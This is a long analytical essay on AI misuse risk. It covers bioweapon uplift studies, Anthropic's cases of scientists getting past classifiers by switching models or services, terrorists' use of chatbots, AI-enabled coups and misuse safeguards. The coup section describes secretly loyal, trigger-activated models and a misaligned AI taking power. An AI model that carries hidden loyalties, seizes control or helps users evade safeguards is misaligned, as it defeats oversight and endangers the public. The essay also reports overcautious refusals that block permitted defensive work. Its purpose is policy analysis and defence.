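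The argument over tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme lacked, has continued alongside the trials. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera argues that even the simplest laboratory work depends on it. Moving a liquid between containers, for example, is sensitive to temperature, humidity and hand speed, and students may need more than fifty attempts to get it right.

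Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that models help with research and planning. But most of the remaining steps are physical, and she concludes that an unskilled person without very substantial resources would find it nearly impossible to complete them all, even if AI made some of them easier.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio reply that critics use the term "tacit knowledge" for very different skills. They sort these skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Carrying out a known procedure in the right order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions or diagnosing an undocumented failure can take years. They argue that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic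 skills, and that many people have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022 alone.

The trial partly supports both sides. At first, so few people passed the warm-up test of handling liquids that the organisers lowered the standard for moving on. Within eight weeks, about 80% had met the original standard. More than half of the internet group also learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. People do seem able to learn basic skills in weeks. But only about one person in seven produced even a harmless virus, although they had everything they needed in the room.

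Jia and colleagues' argument complicates the claim that AI makes the difference. If people can learn basic laboratory skills from videos in a few weeks, they do not need AI to learn them. The danger from novices would then be greater than sceptics think, but AI would account for a smaller share of it. AI would contribute most by supplying the judgement that takes years to develop.

Dario Amodei's answer to the sceptics is that he thinks models change the problem because they can troubleshoot interactively, helping someone work through each failure as it happens. This is plausible, since troubleshooting is what the virology test measures and what models do best in written tests. But participants in Active Site's trial had interactive help for eight weeks, and it was not enough. For Amodei to be right about novices, models need to give better answers than they did in 2025, and novices need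 to notice and report the right symptoms. Rodriguez and colleagues found real progress on the answers, but there is much less evidence about how well novices do their part.

### When the user is already an expert

An experienced biologist can describe a failure accurately, reject a bad suggestion and carry out a good one, so the disappointing results for novices are weak evidence of what experts could do with the same models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, working with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient over several rounds of experiments. This was one procedure in a simple test system, with specialists involved, and making a step more efficient is valuable only if that step was limiting the work. Still, the result shows that a model can contribute to practical laboratory work as well as to written plans.

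Experts are harder to study. The trial leader at METR points out that they are difficult to recruit, that success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and that research with dangerous applications needs closer oversight. So the strongest evidence is about the people furthest from being able to build a weapon. AI could help expert teams past the last few obstacles, but studies of these teams have mostly used written tests.

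Developers distinguish between these groups when they decide how strictly to protect a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. OpenAI's "High" level resembles CB-1 and covers meaningful help for novices. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

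This is compatible with Active Site's result, which came from models of the same year, because a company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists. The trial could not rule out a doubling of success either, and if a company waits for proof of this kind of danger, that proof may come from an attack.

Concern has since moved towards experts. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had not reached CB-2, but warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it wrote that its 2025 models clearly could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer say this of its current models. Anthropic released Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions, including many with legitimate uses.

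These judgements are hard for outsiders to check. The company that sells the model also writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what counts as crossing it. "Significantly" has no agreed numerical definition, so a ratio of 1.7 on a written plan could be judged above or below the threshold.

### Five research programmes with unclear purposes

Anthropic's September report also describes five groups of scientists whose work with Claude might have contributed to biological weapons. As far as the company knows, no other private firm had published such evidence about its own service. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

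In May 2026, Anthropic's safety classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and avoid the immune system. Such work can help people design vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but a military institute was to do the work. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the scientists had been using Claude through a service whose operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same research, and these now emphasised functions that the altered virus had lost.

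Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals. The scientist's group probably had samples of the virus. Classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the scientist used the weakest ones. Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies.

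The remaining three cases got past the classifiers more easily. In one, a customer at a state-linked laboratory had Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The research aimed to identify which genes let a family of viruses disable the body's defences. Researchers need this knowledge to weaken a virus for a vaccine, but it is also needed to strengthen one. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifiers let the work through.

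A fourth scientist built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, though some designs acted on targets involved in paralysis. The fifth redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. That instruction looks suspicious, but people also leave out details to protect a patent or follow their employer's secrecy rules.

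Anthropic could read the conversations in all five cases but could not establish what the work was for. It concludes that filters alone cannot solve this problem, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

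All five involved trained scientists. Most had institutional backing, and some had laboratories suited to dangerous work. The help they got was mostly with reading, analysis and writing, which saved them time. A scientist who finishes an application in an hour instead of several weeks has more time for experiments, and laboratory trials with beginners do not measure that benefit.

Asking the scientist would not always help either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because their superiors had not told them what it was for. A scientist in a similar programme today could sincerely give Claude the wrong purpose for a request.

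## Who gains: individuals, groups and those in power

The scientists in those five programmes could already do much of the work that a biological weapon requires, but nobody has shown that any of them wanted to hurt anyone. Other people want to kill large numbers of strangers, but hardly any of them could do the biology. In January 2026, Amodei argued that this mismatch between ability and intent has protected the world so far, and that AI could end the mismatch.

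### Ability without the temperament

Amodei starts from Joy's point that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Amodei therefore suspects that the people most able to do it are less likely than average to want to. A model that could guide an ordinary person through the work would supply the skill without the years of training that tend to select patient, stable people. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which AI bridges the gap between people with the ability and people with the motive, two groups that hardly overlap.

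Amodei accepts some exceptions, such as Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, the researcher whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. He also addresses the awkward finding that many terrorists are relatively well educated. If an attack is hard to carry out, the people who succeed will be capable, even if capable people are less interested in attacking. He predicts that if attacks became easy, many less able people would start to commit them, as they already commit crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings.

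The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He uses "apocalyptic residual" for the few people in any large population who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He imagines a world where physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Cities would not survive for long, since no government could persuade or deter everyone. He hypothesises that technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless societies get much better at stopping dangerous individuals and at governing the world together.

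Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes no skill to make, so his example needs only a few people willing to use it, and it makes no difference whether skilled people are less violent than others. Amodei worries about weapons that are still hard to make, with AI providing the skill. A company or government can then restrict the model, which would be impossible with Bostrom's bomb. If a capable enough model is open-weight, though, the two situations are much more alike.

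### How many people are both able and willing?

The expected number of people who are both able and willing is

$$E = N \times w$$

where *N* is the number who are able and *w* is the share of them who are willing. If 30,000 people are able and one in a million is willing, *E* is 0.03, which means there is about a 3% chance that even one such person exists. If AI raises the number of able people to 30 million and the share stays the same, *E* is 30.

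Of these three inputs, only the 30,000 is an estimate. It comes from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who in 2022 estimated how many people had the training to assemble a pandemic virus. He worked from the number of people with doctorates in virology and related fields, so the figure reflects qualifications rather than tested ability. The 30 million and the one in a million are round numbers chosen for illustration. Applied to the whole world, one in a million would mean about 8,000 willing people.

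The calculation also assumes that skilled people are as willing as everyone else. The next table varies the share of skilled people who are willing, but keeps the share among newly able people at one in a million.

| How willing the original 30,000 are | Able and willing before AI | Able and willing with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times less than average | 0.003 | About 30 | About 10,000-fold |
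| The same as average | 0.03 | 30 | 1,000-fold |
| Ten times more than average | 0.3 | About 30 | About 100-fold |

If Amodei is right that skilled people are unusually unwilling to attack, the world has been safer than the simple calculation implies, and AI would increase the danger by a larger proportion. But the final number hardly changes, because nearly all of the 30 have only just become able to attack. Skilled people's unwillingness would explain why there have been so few attacks, while the future danger depends on how many people AI makes able and how willing they are.

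The Ivins case is a reason to doubt that skilled people are so unwilling. One attacker among 30,000 is more than thirty times the rate of one in a million. However, a single case is a poor basis for a rate, and more than 30,000 people must have had the relevant training over several decades. Sending letters that killed five people is also very different from trying to start a pandemic.

The 30 million is the weakest number. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the 2023 survey by Hendrycks and co-authors, reasons the same way, predicting that AI assistants could give the skills to orders of magnitude more people and so raise the risks by orders of magnitude. That follows only if AI enables people who had almost no chance of succeeding before. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested a doubling or tripling of the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. Tripling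 everyone's chance would triple the expected number of successful attacks, which is serious but far short of a thousandfold increase. The laboratory trial of the same year found no clear gain for novices.

Amodei thought that, without safeguards, the models of early 2026 were approaching the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process. This was a more limited claim than that they would create 30 million new virologists. If that help enabled only 300,000 people, *E* would be 0.3.

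### Patience and the choice of weapon

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, though he has rarely seen anyone raise it, is that a disturbed loner might not want to carry out a biological attack even if AI made one possible. A disease could easily infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent men. The work might also take months, even with an AI explaining every step, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

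Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would have reason to choose a biological weapon, and only one such person has to carry out an attack for the protection to fail. Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, but he thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

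We can include the objection in the arithmetic. Suppose that of the 30 people who are able and willing to kill on this scale, one in ten would choose a disease over other weapons, one in ten of those would persist for months, and half of the rest would avoid detection. That leaves 0.15 people. Trained scientists are more patient, so suppose that half of them would persist, with the other fractions unchanged. The 0.03 people from before AI then become 0.00075. These figures are invented too, but they show that the objection can make the danger much smaller in absolute terms while AI still multiplies it, here by 200.

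Attackers now show little interest in spreading disease, but that could also change. Amodei observes that mass murderers seem to copy one another's methods. Serial killers were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. So one widely reported attack using disease might change what later attackers try, even if it killed few people.

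### What attackers have chosen so far

Research on terrorism mostly supports the objection. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade, according to a study by Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, cited in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). Extremist groups work under pressure with little time or money, and testing a new weapon exposes them to surveillance and informers. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel in May 2026, similarly argues that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap,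 reliable and easy to adapt, and that many predicted AI threats are still hypothetical.

Some earlier alarms proved false. After the attacks of 2001, senior American officials were preoccupied with terrorists using weapons of mass destruction. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recalls that terrorists then produced only crude weapons of low lethality. The article still concludes that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not, and it calls the current warnings more credible because they come from AI industry leaders instead of politicians. That is a weak reason, since those leaders also benefit when people think their products are powerful.

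Lone attackers use even simpler methods than groups do. According to The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026), the typical attacker is an isolated young man who is radicalised in his bedroom and uses a kitchen knife or the family car. The same article argues that chemical and biological attacks are so complex that security services should notice the planning, and that AI will help them by flagging suspicious purchases. But part of that complexity is the need to find helpers and ask questions, and a plotter who can ask a model instead gives others fewer chances to notice. Broekaret and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, warn against alarmism but expect loosely organised movements and the individuals they inspire to benefit especially from tools that make planning easier.

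Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones if the obstacle that shaped them is disappearing. Carpenter and colleagues call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience "the Lucretius problem". Past attackers may have chosen knives and cars because they preferred them, or because they could not carry out anything harder. The 80% figure is consistent with both explanations, but only the second implies that AI would change much.

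The number of willing people may not stay constant either. *Beyond Misuse* argues that AI can encourage political violence even among people who never use it, by taking their jobs, making them feel they have lost control of their lives, or seeming to threaten humanity. In the formula, AI would then raise *w* as well as *N*. The argument does not include an estimate of the effect's size.

### Boko Haram's AI units

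The most detailed evidence about terrorists' use of AI concerns an organised group. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, published a study in 2026 based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions. Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria whose insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people. Former members told her that foreign Islamic State fighters introduced one faction to AI in about 2023 and gave it laptops and paid subscriptions, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*.

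Both factions set up dedicated AI units. One former commander described a unit of 23 people who worked in a solar-powered room, answering fighters' questions and training senior commanders. NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI* reports that the units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. They used chatbots to learn how to operate captured weapons, troubleshoot explosives and drones, plan raids and work out why earlier attacks had failed.

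Some of the advice was tactical. A former member recalled that the group used to send 200 fighters on an attack and might lose 60, but learned with the help of AI that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. When Nigerian forces dug trenches around their bases to stop motorcycle attacks, a chatbot helped the fighters learn to jump over them. Both examples come from Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. In it, Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" that is less likely to produce new kinds of attack.

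The study has serious limits. Premium Times points out that it contains no forensic evidence or records from AI companies, and Juelich could not independently verify many of the claims. She acknowledges that the interviews show only that former members believed AI made them more effective, not whether it did. The group has fought for 17 years and also learns from experience, so members may credit a chatbot with lessons they would have learned anyway. The detailed accounts are better evidence that the group used AI regularly than that AI caused more deaths.

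The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that none of the uses was a step towards a weapon of mass destruction, though some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. The study supports both the researchers who expect gradual change, because AI made familiar violence easier, and those who worry about motive, because at least some people in the group had thought about something much worse.

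Boko Haram also fits poorly into a division between lone novices and expert states. The group had fighters, weapons, money and people with practical experience, but it lacked some specialist knowledge. A bomb-maker is more likely than a beginner to recognise a bad answer. Answering questions was also somebody's job in the group, which solved the problem of patience that Amodei raises for loners.

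### Predictions about the first major attack

Juelich also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* with three others. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published it in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what caused it. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

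Stephen Casper, another co-author, explained their reasoning in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). They count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the model involved to be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards. He sees credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not already. He expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas, because they have usually been about six months behind.

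He is less certain about chemical and biological attacks, where there has been no major incident and less open research. He says that in one attack in India, someone consulted models about making harmful substances such as the poison ricin. This suggests that some attackers are interested, but not that the models could have guided them through to a working weapon.

Predictions that can fail are valuable in a field full of vague warnings, but the one about the type of model is fairly hard to prove wrong. It would fail only if the attackers used a well-protected closed model, and after an attack people might decide that the model had not been well protected. The threshold also covers very different events. Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway would easily have met it, but so could a purely financial cyberattack that injured no one.

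A bombing or drone attack planned with AI would fall outside the paper's three categories, even if it killed hundreds. Yet the Boko Haram interviews describe this kind of violence, and it accounts for most terrorism. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument for AI companies to treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks when asked, according to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* in Homeland Security News Wire. A written plan is more useful to someone planning a bombing than to someone planning a biological attack, because fewer difficult steps remain.

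### Do capable actors gain more?

So far, most of the confirmed gains have gone to people who already had some skill or an organisation behind them. Boko Haram's units included engineers. The intelligence services and criminal groups that used Claude to break into networks already had targets, infrastructure and ways to use what they stole. Juelich also reports that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, used Claude Code to program a rocket's guidance system, work that would otherwise have needed an engineer. They presumably already had the rocket and people to test it.

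This pattern may partly reflect what investigators can see, since a large group leaves traces and produces defectors, while a loner who asks a chatbot for help and then gives up leaves almost no trace. Hacking is an exception, because ready-made agents have let some beginners carry out real break-ins. For physical work, the evidence that AI helps is much stronger for experienced groups than for beginners.

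AI adds less to a large state's ability to destroy than to an individual's or small group's, because a large state can already build terrible weapons. Fear of retaliation usually holds such a state back, and designing weapons faster does not remove that fear. But Amodei is not sure that nuclear deterrence would work against a country with far more powerful AI. That country might find and strike submarines, interfere with the satellites that detect launches, or use surveillance and propaganda to take control of another state so gradually that there was never an obvious moment to retaliate.

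Amodei therefore worries about different actors depending on the harm. If destruction is much easier to cause than to prevent, defenders have to deal with the most numerous threats, which are likely to come from small actors. Seizing power depends on becoming stronger than everyone else, so the greatest danger comes from actors who are already powerful. He thinks the danger of a seizure of power probably deserves substantially more concern. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei runs one of those companies and wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of his competitors, so his ranking should be examined carefully, though not rejected for that reason.

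### Taking power without followers

Loners who want to commit mass murder have usually lacked the skill, while rulers who want to become tyrants have depended on thousands of skilled people who might not cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence, even in established democracies. They think the people most likely to stage such a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

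They describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. The first is an AI workforce loyal to one person. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and civil servants can resign, but machines that obey only the head of state would do neither. Such a workforce could arise without a plot. During a military crisis, a government might rush to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, without settling which comes first if they conflict. The commander would learn which the robots put first by giving them an illegal order.

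The second is a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could replace staff with obedient systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, some of which could eventually control military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that behave normally until a particular signal appears, so hidden behaviour is possible in principle. Getting it past military testing would be much harder, unless the company was far ahead of its inspectors.

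The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. They could use these systems to build new weapons without workers who might expose them, or to take over the army's existing machines. They might not need the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

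After a coup, a ruler could use AI to replace supporters as well as opponents. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines did the work, and allies could no longer threaten to withdraw their help. Davidson and co-authors consider this especially dangerous because a ruler who depends on nobody could stay in power indefinitely.

All three mechanisms need AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. The first two also require governments or armies to give AI an important role. The hacking results of 2026 show that AI models are closer to having one of the necessary skills, and *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause political disruption. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. A group that shuts down a ministry's computers still has to persuade or force other people to accept its orders, and no current system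 can replace an army.

Others might also try to stop this, since courts, legislatures, rival companies and soldiers all have reasons to object to machines that obey one person. Davidson and co-authors expect such resistance, and do not think AI will be loyal to leaders by default. But they worry that a determined leader could overcome the resistance during an emergency or under pressure from a foreign rival. They think having several equally capable AI companies would make a coup less likely, but not impossible.

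Another objection is that the plotter would have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power cannot easily use people to keep the AI under control, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. This might deter a careful plotter, but an ambitious one might not notice the problem. Davidson and co-authors accept that a coup could succeed for a while before the systems turned on its leader. The possibility of misalignment therefore adds to the plotter's own risk without making the plot less dangerous for everyone else.

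The motive to seize power is not rare. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 attempted coups since 1950, about half of which succeeded. Few people are in a position to attempt a coup, but the share of them who seem willing is much larger than one in a million, so arguments about the patience of disturbed loners are no reason to worry less about coups.

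Replacing human helpers with AI benefits a lone attacker and a ruler in the same way, because each helper might refuse to take part or expose the plan. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that ruins it. The chance that none of them does is about 0.6%. If AI replaced 90 of the officers, that chance would rise to about 60%, roughly a hundredfold increase. In the earlier example of a small plot, replacing all five helpers multiplied the chance of keeping the secret by only 1.7. A ruler can therefore gain far more than a lone attacker, because the ruler depended on many more people.

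Real officers watch what the others do, so they may all obey a leader who looks likely to win, or all desert one who looks weak. Because the calculation treats their decisions as independent, it exaggerates how fragile a coup is when officers expect it to succeed. Even so, commanders have to worry about which way their officers will go, and they would not have that worry with machines that reliably obeyed them.

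AI gives a lone attacker expertise, which a ruler may not need. A ruler can already employ experts and mainly gains obedience from AI. Companies may be less able to refuse a ruler than a terrorist. A company can train its model to reject a terrorist's request and ban the account, but a ruler may be able to order the company to comply, or run a model on the state's own computers.

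## What can be done, and at which step

A company can ban a terrorist's account, but a government whose account is banned may be able to order the company to restore it, and a thief may be using someone else's account. No single safeguard works against all three, so defenders put obstacles at several points between the intention and the harm.

Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call this path the "Misuse Chain". Early measures limit who gets a dangerous capability. Later ones keep a misuse from doing damage, as when a social network blocks a fake pornographic image, and the last ones punish the offender or help the victim. Early measures tend to block more legitimate work than later ones do. For example, a model that refuses to write about violence hinders crime novelists as well as propagandists. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer later measures where they work.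 They think restrictions on capabilities are most justified when the harm would be very large, when later measures are weak, or when a developer can restrict the capability precisely.

| Where the obstacle is | Examples | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Training, refusals, classifiers | Computing, blocked legitimate work | Users can strip safeguards from open-weight models |
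| Access | Identity checks, restricted releases | Delay and paperwork | A trusted user may have a bad purpose |
| Accounts | Monitoring, bans | Privacy, reviewers' time | Each company sees only its own service |
| Checkpoints outside AI | DNA screening, payment checks | Slower orders and payments | Some suppliers do not take part |
| Society | Software patches, vaccines, hospitals | Public and private money | Most of it is slow |

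Long projects are fragile because the chances of success at each step multiply, and this also helps defenders. Four independent obstacles that each stop half of all attempts would together let through about 6%. Real obstacles overlap, so more attempts would get through. For example, someone who steals a trusted customer's account has got past the access check and probably some of the monitoring too.

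### Refusals and classifiers

The first obstacle to misuse is training the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tested Astra on forbidden hacking requests designed to get around its refusals, and Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote and ran this test itself, and even the higher rate would do little to stop a persistent user whom nobody was monitoring.

Developers add classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and can block them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

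Classifiers cost money each time someone uses the model. Amodei reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping its safeguards whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone kept them. Suppose a developer sells answers for $100 that cost $60 to produce, including $3 for classifiers. Dropping the classifiers raises its profit from $40 to $43, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Once one developer drops its classifiers, the others get less safety for the money they spend on theirs, because malicious customers can switch to that developer.

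So far, the largest American developers have mostly added safeguards, perhaps because an attack traced to one of their models could cost them far more than 5%. Smaller companies with less reputation to lose may decide against them. Amodei concludes that one company acting voluntarily can't solve the problem. He wants laws that begin with transparency, and thinks it may soon be time for more specific rules on biological weapons. Such rules would also benefit Anthropic commercially, because it already pays for classifiers and some competitors don't.

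### Restricted releases and verified users

OpenAI sells most customers a version of Astra with limited hacking skills. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this version reviews code and writes patches but refuses more advanced requests, such as building a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Defenders often want that proof so they can decide which flaws to fix first. At launch, only a small group of testers got the full capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

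A user's level of access can make a large difference to how much help a model gives. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced security requests in tests. GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards completed 1.5%. In Daybreak Blue, the first tier for approved defenders, OpenAI removes its outer filters, but the model still refused nearly everything and completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers only in the second tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Attackers without access to Daybreak Red therefore lose nearly all of this help, but so do defenders who don't qualify.

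Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Studying malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, and building tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but longer in late 2026 |
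| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Applicants have to prove who they are. A small testing firm without recognised industry credentials can join the second tier if it has been in business for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse. It also requires members to replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Under this rule, the ShinyHunters affiliate who used a victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks would have had to steal a replacement key to continue.

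These checks burden honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had often refused requests from many defenders. Anthropic warns that even approved members may find permitted work blocked. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might flag legitimate activity by mistake.

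Vetting is also better at confirming who people are than what they intend. Bruce Ivins, whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters, worked in a government laboratory and would presumably have passed most checks. The schemes also give a few companies a say in who can defend themselves with the best tools. Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier in collaboration with the US government, so a power company in a country on bad terms with Washington might struggle to get access. OpenAI has a commercial interest as well, and according to Fortune it regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

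### When every request looks legitimate

Most tasks in a large harmful project are ordinary, such as translating a message, fixing a program or summarising a paper. The project's purpose may become visible only when someone looks at many requests together. Because a general-purpose model can do so many of these tasks, the company that runs it may see more of the project than any bookshop, freelance programmer or laboratory supplier ever did.

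A simple calculation shows how weak clues add up. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask about a sensitive topic means harm, and that each request of a certain kind is 1.5 times as likely to come from such a person as from an honest one. If the requests are independent evidence, then after *n* of them

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{honest})} = \frac{1}{9999} \times 1.5^{n}$$

One request raises the probability of a harmful purpose only from 0.01% to 0.015%, which would not justify refusing anyone. Twenty requests raise it to about 25%. That justifies having a person review the account, but if the company banned everyone at that level, about three out of four bans would be of honest users.

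The real probability would be even lower, because requests are rarely independent. A vaccine researcher asks twenty related questions for one reason, so the later questions add little evidence. Anthropic read long conversations with the five groups of scientists whose work worried it and still could not tell what the research was for.

Companies are nevertheless trying to detect more patterns of misuse across conversations and products. OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at using information from several conversations. Anthropic bases its risk score on a person's activity across its chat service, its coding agent and the interface that lets other software use Claude. This requires companies to keep and examine more of what customers write, including unpublished research and confidential details of their security. Even then, a company can see misuse only of its own models, as Mishcon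 de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out.

In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, finds Anthropic's September 2026 cases encouraging because the company detected and disrupted all of them. Anthropic also shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. But a company can only publish the cases it detects, so a perfect record among published cases doesn't show how many it missed.

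### Screening orders for DNA

A person who wants to make a biological weapon still needs biological material, however good an AI model's advice is. Laboratories buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order, and those companies can check orders no matter which model the customer used. They compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If either check raises a concern, they ask what the DNA is for before deciding whether to make it.

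Many DNA suppliers screened orders voluntarily, with poor results in at least one test. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused one of the deadliest pandemics in history. Turning DNA into a working virus takes further laboratory skill, so the result does not mean that anyone who placed such an order could have started a pandemic.

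DNA suppliers have an incentive to skip screening, much as AI developers have one to skip classifiers. Gammack, who works in the DNA synthesis industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning down a sale, which a less careful supplier may then win. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in asking Congress to make screening a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that the burden falls mainly on the DNA suppliers, so the rule would cost the AI companies little.

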